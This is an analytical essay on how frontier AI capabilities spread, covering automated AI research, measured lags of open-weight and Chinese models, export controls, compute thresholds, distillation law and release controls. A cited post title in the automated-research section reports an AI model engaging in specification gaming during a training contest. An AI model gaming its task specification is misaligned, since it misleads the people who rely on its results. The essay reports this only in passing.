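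Those who see compute as the bottleneck reply that nothing in the history of language models resembles this. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute by less than a factor of ten in small runs, and the big savings appeared only at scale. Byrnes answers that these measurements describe one family of algorithms and are no evidence about a different one. That is fair, but it also means that progress in language models can't support the prediction. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Byrnes estimates 5 to 25 years but admits that nobody really knows.

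### AI systems that do the research

Automated research could push in the opposite direction. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a laboratory with ten times the compute could run ten times as many researchers as well as ten times as many experiments. Ideas would also have fewer ways to spread to other laboratories, because human researchers change jobs and talk at conferences, while copies of a model would do neither and the laboratory could keep their work unpublished.

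*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* works out when this process would speed itself up without any additional chips or staff:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

The paper sets the first term at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It sets the third at 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index must raise research effort by more than 15 per cent.

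Anthropic's staff reported that one of its models made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), an increase of about 9 per cent. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point is probably rising, so the process could cross the threshold later.

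Faster progress can concentrate power even if followers fall no further behind in time. Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader and methods become three times as efficient each year. The leader's methods are then 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's. If automated research raised the yearly improvement to thirtyfold, the same seven-month lag would make the leader's methods 7.3 times as efficient, and the difference in capability would be much larger.

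People who doubt that AI progress will explode argue that compute would limit it. A thousand automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would have to wait to run experiments. If most gains come from scaling up a few ideas, new ideas alone won't replace larger training runs. For these reasons, Epoch AI leans towards expecting strong bottlenecks, though it also describes ways around them, such as ideas that help at every scale or better environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the time needed to collect data would slow an explosion but not stop one.

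This reply addresses concerns about speed but not about concentration. Compute bottlenecks would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but if research has to wait for experiments, the companies with the most chips will do the most research and produce a larger share of new ideas.

### What automated researchers can do so far

Companies are already devoting far more compute to AI research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less. The paper also cites an Anthropic comparison in which a model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

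Finding new methods is harder. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers had models propose ideas, ran the experiments automatically and gave the models the results. The best training recipe reached a target in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the starting recipe. But the ideas usually stopped getting better early in the search. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas, it settled on simple ones, which raised the average result but not the best.

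Newer models do better. Prime Intellect gave agents a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the others, but no agent invented a fundamentally new method. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with an image classifier. Fable sped up training by starting with small images and enlarging them, a well-known trick that nobody had used in that contest's public record. Spotting that an idea from one field works in another is part of research, and it is valuable when the ideas are already published.

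A useful method also has to work outside the setting where it was found. Researchers gave agents 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. Each task required them to improve one part of a system and show that the improvement carried over to other settings and scales. The agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and they found tuning easier than inventing new methods.

All these tests are tiny compared with a frontier training run, so they can't show whether an agent's ideas would still work at that scale. They also measure the kind of research in which having little compute is the smallest disadvantage. Anyone can rent the same agents or download a slightly weaker one, and a small developer could use them to test data filters or tune its software. At present, automated research probably helps followers as well as leaders. It would favour the leaders much more if the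 best agents became unavailable to outsiders, or if agents became good enough to plan experiments that only a few companies can afford.

### Signs of a change

A breakthrough that takes little compute to find should first appear as an unusually large compute saving in a small training run. For the saving to be credible, the model must have started from random weights, learned without a teacher model's answers, and done well on a broad set of tasks, since a narrow benchmark can make distillation look a thousand times more efficient than it is. The evidence would be most convincing if outside researchers reproduced the result on ordinary hardware within weeks.

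Concentration through automated research would be harder to see from outside, because the new methods would stay inside the laboratory. Followers would fall further behind even though their share of the world's chips had not changed. Leading companies might publish less, hold back their best models for longer and need fewer researchers for each new model. Each of these changes could have another cause. For example, companies already keep methods secret for commercial reasons, and tighter controls on distillation could also slow followers.

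The laboratories could settle much of this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that they publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They could also randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare their progress. If extra compute helped much more than extra staff, rivals with few chips would have trouble keeping up in research, however many good people or copies of a good model they had.

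## How long capabilities take to spread

Developers with a tenth of the leaders' chips are three to eight months behind, according to most of the recent measurements by several organisations. If new methods depended mainly on compute, these developers should be far behind and losing ground.

### How to measure a lag

The basic method is to choose a score, find the first model from each group to reach it, and subtract one release date from the other. For example, Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and judged it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 187 days, or about six months.

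An overall score has to combine many tests of different difficulty. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j)))

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works similarly, but it also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

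Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so researchers need a rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3's ECI score fell between those of two American models. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the release of the weaker model, 4.4 months counting from the release of the stronger one, and 6.1 months comparing trend lines for the two countries. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis used a looser rule, under which an open-weight model has caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. This gives an average lag of four months, which rises to six if the best estimate of the open-weight model's score has to be higher than the closed model's.

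The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each one matches a frontier model that is five months old. The lag is five months on release day, grows to nine just before the next release, and averages seven. UK and US government testers usually compare release dates, which gives the shortest lag in this cycle. Epoch AI's figures are averages that include the wait between releases.

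### The measurements

Two of the measurements cover only hacking ability: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on more specialised questions, such as how soon a home computer can match the frontier.

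| Source and date | Followers | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | General ability | 12 or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General ability | 3.5 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese models | General ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
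| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | 6; 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
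| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon's Ergo | Frontier scores since 2024 | 3; 6 |

Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 (third row), which OpenAI released in March 2023 and DeepSeek-V2 matched in May 2024. Open-weight models were sometimes much closer to the frontier, because they included Meta's. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Today nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese and open-weight lags should be similar.

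A gaming computer with a consumer graphics card can't run Kimi K3, so its owner has to wait until a developer gets the same ability into a much smaller model. When Epoch AI measured this delay, it was a year or less. A few rival developers could match one company's new capability after some months, and households with gaming computers could use it not long after that.

Some open-weight developers have plenty of compute. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips, but its Ergo model was almost twice as far behind the frontier as Moonshot's model. Amazon may not have been aiming for the frontier with Ergo, so the comparison shows only that owning many chips isn't enough to keep a developer's models close to it.

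In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured a week later, was three months behind, but it would be too early to see an effect, since a model released in December got most of its training before the controls tightened.

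### One model, four different lags

Kimi K3's estimated lag behind American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. The day after its release in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten every American model at building the visible parts of websites, so its lag on that test was zero. On an index from Artificial Analysis, in which agents and short programming tasks make up 58 per cent of the weight, scaling01 put K3 about one and a half months behind. On the ECI, which covers more mathematics and reasoning, the lag was four to five months.

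K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any program, while K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents this weakness as evidence for the distillation accusations, presumably because American companies block many answers about hacking and so leave less to copy.

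UK AISI's earlier results also varied with the length of the task. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the exercises and more than seven on the network. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations, but the simulations are closer to what an attacker would want a model to do.

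### Tuning for the tests

Developers know which public benchmarks outsiders will look at and can train a model on tasks that closely resemble them. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI committed in advance to a set of tests, including some private ones, and found that V4 Pro lagged by eight months.

The contrast is clearest in programming. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing faults in real software, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini showed almost the same pattern, with 73 per cent on the public test and 41 on the private one. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest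 models from the rest, since most good models now have similar scores on SWE-bench. Under either explanation, the public test makes the lag look shorter than it is.

Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 to K3 for their daily work, even though K3 scored higher on the set of benchmarks they had chosen.

### Finished models that nobody outside can use

A lag between release dates leaves out the time a developer holds a finished model back:

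lag between finishing dates = lag between release dates + leader's delay − follower's delay

Delays between finishing a model and releasing it make every lag measured from release dates look shorter than it is. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Fable came out. Suppose that a Chinese developer released a model matching Fable seven months after Fable came out, and had held that model back for only a week, which Lambert considers usual for Chinese companies. The real lag would be about ten and a half months. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are nothing new, so the delays can't explain why followers now seem to catch up faster.

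Withheld models matter even more for the forward-looking gap. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a preview of Mythos on 7 April 2026. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos's estimated ECI score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the preview, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The backward-looking gap was only about half as long, because no Chinese model was close to Mythos. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by October and two other American models had scored higher, so anyone could now see the progress that the July comparisons had missed.

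### More progress in each month

A lag that stays the same in months becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. If the length of tasks the leader's model can complete doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can complete tasks half as long. If it doubles every 131 days, as in METR's recent tests, the same follower can complete tasks only a third as long.

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the time between new frontier models has also fallen, from 213 days in the early scaling era to 51 days in the current one. A four-month lag used to be about half the gap between models and is now more than double it.

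Epoch AI therefore also reports the gap in points. Open-weight models were 7 points behind on average up to October 2025 and 8 points behind in the first five months of 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether the gap really grew.

### Does each new gap close twice as fast?

Cloutier and colleagues also timed the cycle of breakthrough and imitation they describe, and found that open-weight models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model in each era as in the one before.

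| Era | First closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 17 to 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1 preview | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The first figure depends on whether the count starts in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched with an earlier version of the model, or in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

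Gaps seem to open when a company finds a new kind of training and shrink once others work out the method, which fits the argument that ideas spread quickly. The halving of catch-up time between eras is much less certain, because it rests on three cases and on the choice of the model that starts each era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same agent benchmarks, and open-weight models needed six months to match it. If the last era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, catch-up time fell by less than a third from the era before. Within the first era, open-weight models took at least 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo but only seven to come within two points of GPT-4o, so followers can speed up without a change of era.

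The halving also can't go on for long. If it did, a fourth era would have a lag of two or three months, but Epoch AI thinks a follower needs perhaps three months for its training run alone. A follower that catches up with an era's first model may also still be behind the leader. Three days after Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored almost 7 points higher on the ECI.

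### Shorter than the formula predicts

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lag formula gave 11 months when methods improve threefold a year and both developers' compute grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and that rate converts a measured lag into a gap in effective compute:

effective gap = 12^(lag in years)

A lag of seven months corresponds to a 4.3-fold gap in effective compute, and a lag of four months to a 2.3-fold gap. Since the gap in actual compute is tenfold, the follower's compute must be between 2.3 and 4.4 times as effective as the leader's. The table also shows this factor for two other growth rates. The lower rate assumes that compute grows only as fast as the world's total, and the higher rate assumes that methods improve tenfold a year.

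| Measured lag | Effective gap at 12-fold growth | Factor to explain at 12-fold growth | At 7.8-fold growth | At 40-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 months | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 months | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

Distillation could account for the whole factor if Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is right. A follower also needs less compute for experiments when the leader has already shown which kind of training works.

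Some of the factor may come from how people measure lags. If the leader holds its models back for as long as Anthropic seems to have held Mythos, a measured lag of seven months is really ten and a half. The effective gap is then almost ninefold, which leaves hardly anything to explain. Tuning for benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter. So does using whichever of several companies did best as the follower, because one of them is likely to have had a lucky run.

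The tenfold gap is also uncertain, because it compares companies' total spending on compute. The leaders use many of their chips to serve customers, so the gap in compute for research and training may be smaller. For individual models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 11 times as many as the 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. K2.5 came out 173 days later and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. In that time, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 if they improve threefold a year, or 3 if they improve tenfold. That leaves a factor of about 4 to 7 unexplained, somewhat more than the lags suggest.

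Comparing K2.5 with xAI's Grok 4 gives a very different result. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 86 times as many as K2.5, and scored slightly lower. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models speculative. Distillation, undisclosed finishing dates and tuning for benchmarks could each produce a factor of 2 or more, and the lags alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

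## Which rules work when ideas dominate and which when compute does

A government that wants to slow the spread of AI capabilities can restrict chips, put duties on large training runs, stop ideas and model outputs from leaving a company, or control the release of finished models. Followers are only three to eight months behind, so if a rule restricts the wrong input, the capability may spread before the rule has any effect.

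### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict compute. The United States can apply them even to chips made in Taiwan, because the factories depend on American technology. An exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally refuses one for sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, and for similar or weaker chips. Officials now consider sales of these chips to China case by case. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and the exporter must show that shipments to China won't delay any American order or exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

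Few of the chips have arrived. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China allowed ByteDance and Tencent to import some in August, but most of each company's allowance, up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, then stopped without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

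An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Beijing kept them out to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology. The low import figures are therefore poor evidence that American controls work.

The controls also left a gap, because a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could rent the advanced chips that it needed a licence to buy. The licence requirement has applied since November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. The bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of the rental gap by requiring licences for data centres that supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies. It also requires licences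 for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H200s would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for the Horinger site, 760 chips could train a model like DeepSeek's R1 in about 100 days. Grok 4's training run, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would take them 35 years.

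The rule therefore obstructs frontier training much more than research. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 chips in each of twenty unconnected data centres and run different experiments in each. Judging by Barnett's catalogue, that is more than enough hardware for most published innovations. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption works only if data centres know what their customers are running. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule cannot have had much effect on any model released so far.

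Smuggling is the other weakness. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for about a million H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips a year earlier was 660,000.

Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without export controls, so it is hard to measure how much the controls have lengthened the lag. The lag formula gives a rough estimate. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, methods improve threefold a year and the follower's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, its lag is 13 months. Losing a little over a quarter of its compute, the share that Chinese companies rent abroad, would add two months. If its compute instead grew only 1.4-fold a year, the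 lag would be six months longer. Export controls therefore have the most effect when they slow compute growth for several years, and they are a poor emergency response to a particular model.

Export controls on chips do very little to stop the spread of a capability that needs few chips or that anyone can download. They may also become less effective over time, since Chinese companies that can't rely on American suppliers have more reason to buy Chinese chips. James says Chinese-made chips have already cornered the country's market.

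### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines which developers have to test their models, report incidents and publish their safety plans, but it doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

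Compute thresholds work well as long as only large training runs produce new capabilities. Three models with similar ECI scores show that thresholds are much worse at tracking a capability as it spreads.

| Model | Estimated training operations | ECI score | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Below | Below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Above | Below |
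| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Slightly under 148 | Above | Above |

The three models are about equally capable, but the two laws would sort them into three groups. Epoch AI considers its figures for the two American models speculative, so GPT-5 could be on the other side of California's threshold. Even so, K2.5 would need almost twice its estimated compute to reach the lower threshold.

Rising efficiency makes this happen to every capability eventually. If a capability first takes C operations and the compute needed falls by a factor a each year, the time until it drops below a threshold is

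t = ln(C / threshold) / ln a

A developer that distils a rival's model reaches the same capability sooner. The table gives the time in months to reach a capability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The rows with distillation assume that it cuts the compute needed by a further factor of four, in line with Epoch AI's guess.

| | Below 10²⁶ | Below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve threefold a year | 18 | 43 |
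| The same, with distillation | 2 | 28 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 8 | 20 |
| The same, with distillation | 1 | 13 |

California's law could therefore stop covering new models with this capability within months of the capability first appearing, unless their developers use more compute than they need.

Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up. With a threefold yearly improvement, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ after five years, close to the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then many companies and universities could afford a training run of that size, and most of their models would be harmless. Kembery adds that nobody has settled what evidence should justify a change or who should decide.

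The European Commission can partly remedy this by imposing the same duties on a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. But someone has to notice the model first. Until then, as Kembery points out, the developer alone judges whether it is safe to release.

A rule can also count the compute used to generate a distilled model's training data. The preamble of the EU AI Act says that the total includes compute spent on generating synthetic data. For distilled models, this adds very little relative to the EU threshold. Writing the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for its student models would have taken R1 about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.003 per cent of the threshold. MiniMax may have collected as many as 325 billion tokens from Claude. Even if Claude used 200 billion weights per token, generating them would have taken 1.3 per cent of the threshold.

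Nearly all of the compute behind such text went into training the teacher. A law that added the teacher's training compute to the student's total would cover distilled models, but it would also cover someone who spent $300 adapting a small Qwen model. New York's legislature tried a compromise. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, $5 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the clause would have covered models of about K2.5's size but not the small models distilled from R1. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has no separate rule for distilled models, so New York's final version may not have one either.

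Enforcing a clause like this also requires proof that a developer used a particular teacher model. Developers rarely admit it, and the teacher's owner may have only a record of suspicious accounts.

### Security and secrecy at laboratories

If only one company has an idea, that company's security matters more than any control on chips. How easily it can protect a secret depends partly on how much data a thief would have to copy. Toner told the Senate that the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. A thief who could secretly send 100 megabits a second would need almost three days to copy three terabytes, so a company can limit outgoing traffic and look for large transfers. Those measures don't protect an algorithmic secret that fits in a few sentences. A dataset is more like the weights, but size alone doesn't protect it. The hackers who broke into Mercor took four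 terabytes.

Toner cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found many security improvements that AI companies could make immediately. Resisting more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period.

Limits on publishing research would go further, because they would cover ideas that companies now share openly. They would be hard to impose, since American export law generally exempts published information, and they would not cover research published in other countries. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, and American developers use them. If only American laboratories stopped publishing, Chinese companies would lose one source of ideas, but so would American universities and small developers that can't afford to run the experiments themselves.

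Secrecy delays followers most when they can't get more chips, so it works better alongside chip controls than alone. When chips are the only scarce input, a company mainly has to guard its weights.

Secrecy can also keep governments from finding out what a company has built. Toner argues that the conflict between secrecy and oversight is smaller than it looks, because governments mostly need information other than trade secrets: the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals a developer trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and figures on how much of its research AI already does. A developer could give sensitive results to the government alone, or let an auditor examine them on its premises, without revealing how it trains its models.

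### Action against distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by groups mostly based in China. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that the administration planned to share intelligence on these campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which proposes sanctions.

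Sokhansanj argues that large-scale covert distillation generally isn't theft in law, although officials call it that. Copyright can protect a model's code, but a distiller never sees the code, and text that an AI system writes without enough human authorship has no copyright. Collecting answers doesn't copy a patented method either. Trade secret law protects only information that the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and AI companies sell their models' answers to anyone with an account.

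The closest precedent Sokhansanj finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied software, and the distillation cases involve neither.

A distiller usually breaks the seller's terms of service, which is normally a matter of contract and not a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against hacking applies to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not to people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Sokhansanj thinks the law might apply to someone who uses false accounts to return after a company has cut them off. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions for entering other people's credentials on a public website to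 extract protected records.

On this view the offence is the fraud, whatever the customer wanted the answers for. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) similarly argues that the United States should use sanctions to punish industrial-scale fraud but leave distillation alone, because almost every AI company does it and no ban could be enforced against customers who turn ordinary answers into training data. Fedasiuk also expects that stopping the fraud campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

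Part of Sokhansanj's argument may already be out of date. In July Sokhansanj conceded that a trade secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later OpenAI described a campaign to extract hidden reasoning. Toner also notes that a competitor who uses distillation to recreate a company's training data could be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The law seems fairly clear on ordinary answers but not on hidden reasoning.

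The distinction between fraud and theft matters because, if model outputs became property, their owner could act against an American university that trained on them as well as against Moonshot. Sokhansanj objects that the leading companies trained their own models on public text, published research and their users' conversations, and that property rights would let them stop others from learning in the same way.

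Whatever the law, action against distillation works only for capabilities that followers can't easily get elsewhere. It could matter a good deal in a new field where only closed models give good answers, but it does little once an open-weight model can serve as the teacher or a developer has enough compute to train its own model through practice. Blocking accounts also leaves other routes open, such as buying third parties' conversations with a model, which the model's owner can hardly detect (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Stricter filters flag some legitimate customers, and Toner warns that this could make American companies less competitive.

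The misconduct that would justify sanctions is hard to prove. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces could show that a developer trained on text from an American model, but not whether the text came from fraudulent accounts, a legitimate purchase or the open web. Under Fedasiuk's rule, only the use of fraudulent accounts would justify sanctions.

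### Control of release

Governments can also act on the finished model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order on AI had called only for a voluntary framework, under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

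The June order could work because customers used the models only on machines that Anthropic controlled. It didn't matter whether the scarce input had been an idea, a dataset or compute. If Anthropic had published the weights on 11 June, an order the next day would have achieved almost nothing.

This kind of control stops customers from using a model and rivals from distilling it, but it doesn't slow a rival that is developing the same capability independently. When the idea behind the capability is well known and many companies have enough chips, a government would have to restrain all of those companies, including the ones in other countries.

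American law is not well prepared for this. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models, excluding weights that their developer had published. The government never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on rented chips removed it. The government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did in June, but no general rule establishes in advance which models developers may release or export.

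Kimi K3 raised the opposite problem, because nobody in Washington could withdraw it. Fedasiuk describes two camps. One wanted to restrict or ban Chinese models in American infrastructure because of the security risks and the alleged theft. The other, which included many software engineers who used these models, warned that restricting software would do harm and denied the theft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese ones that were better value.

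The administration took a position between the two. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, it defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation but threatened sanctions over covert distillation on an industrial scale. It could also put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access to them without a licence. When asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, OpenAI's Greg Brockman called it technical. Martindale reports that by September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

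### The case for wide access and the case against

People who favour open weights often worry about concentrated power. If only three companies can offer the best models, they can raise prices, refuse customers and decide what the models output. When many companies can host the same weights, no single company can shut a customer out, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. Kembery adds that a small model on a person's own device keeps private data away from cloud companies, and cites concerns that over-regulation could let a few actors or values predominate. Sokhansanj makes a similar argument for distillation, because compute and user data are already concentrated in a few companies.

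Their opponents reply that wide access includes access for people who want to do harm. If a company discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights, it can only warn people. Openness also spreads power less evenly than it seems to, because most users of a model as large as K3 still depend on a company with the chips to run it.

Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes can be reversed. A government that wrongly holds back a model can allow its release a year later, but a developer can't take back a model it wrongly published. This seems to favour caution, unless a company uses that year to automate its research and pull far ahead. Its rivals might then never catch up, and releasing the old model would not close the gap. How much this risk matters depends on how well automated research works and whether anyone outside the company can see it.

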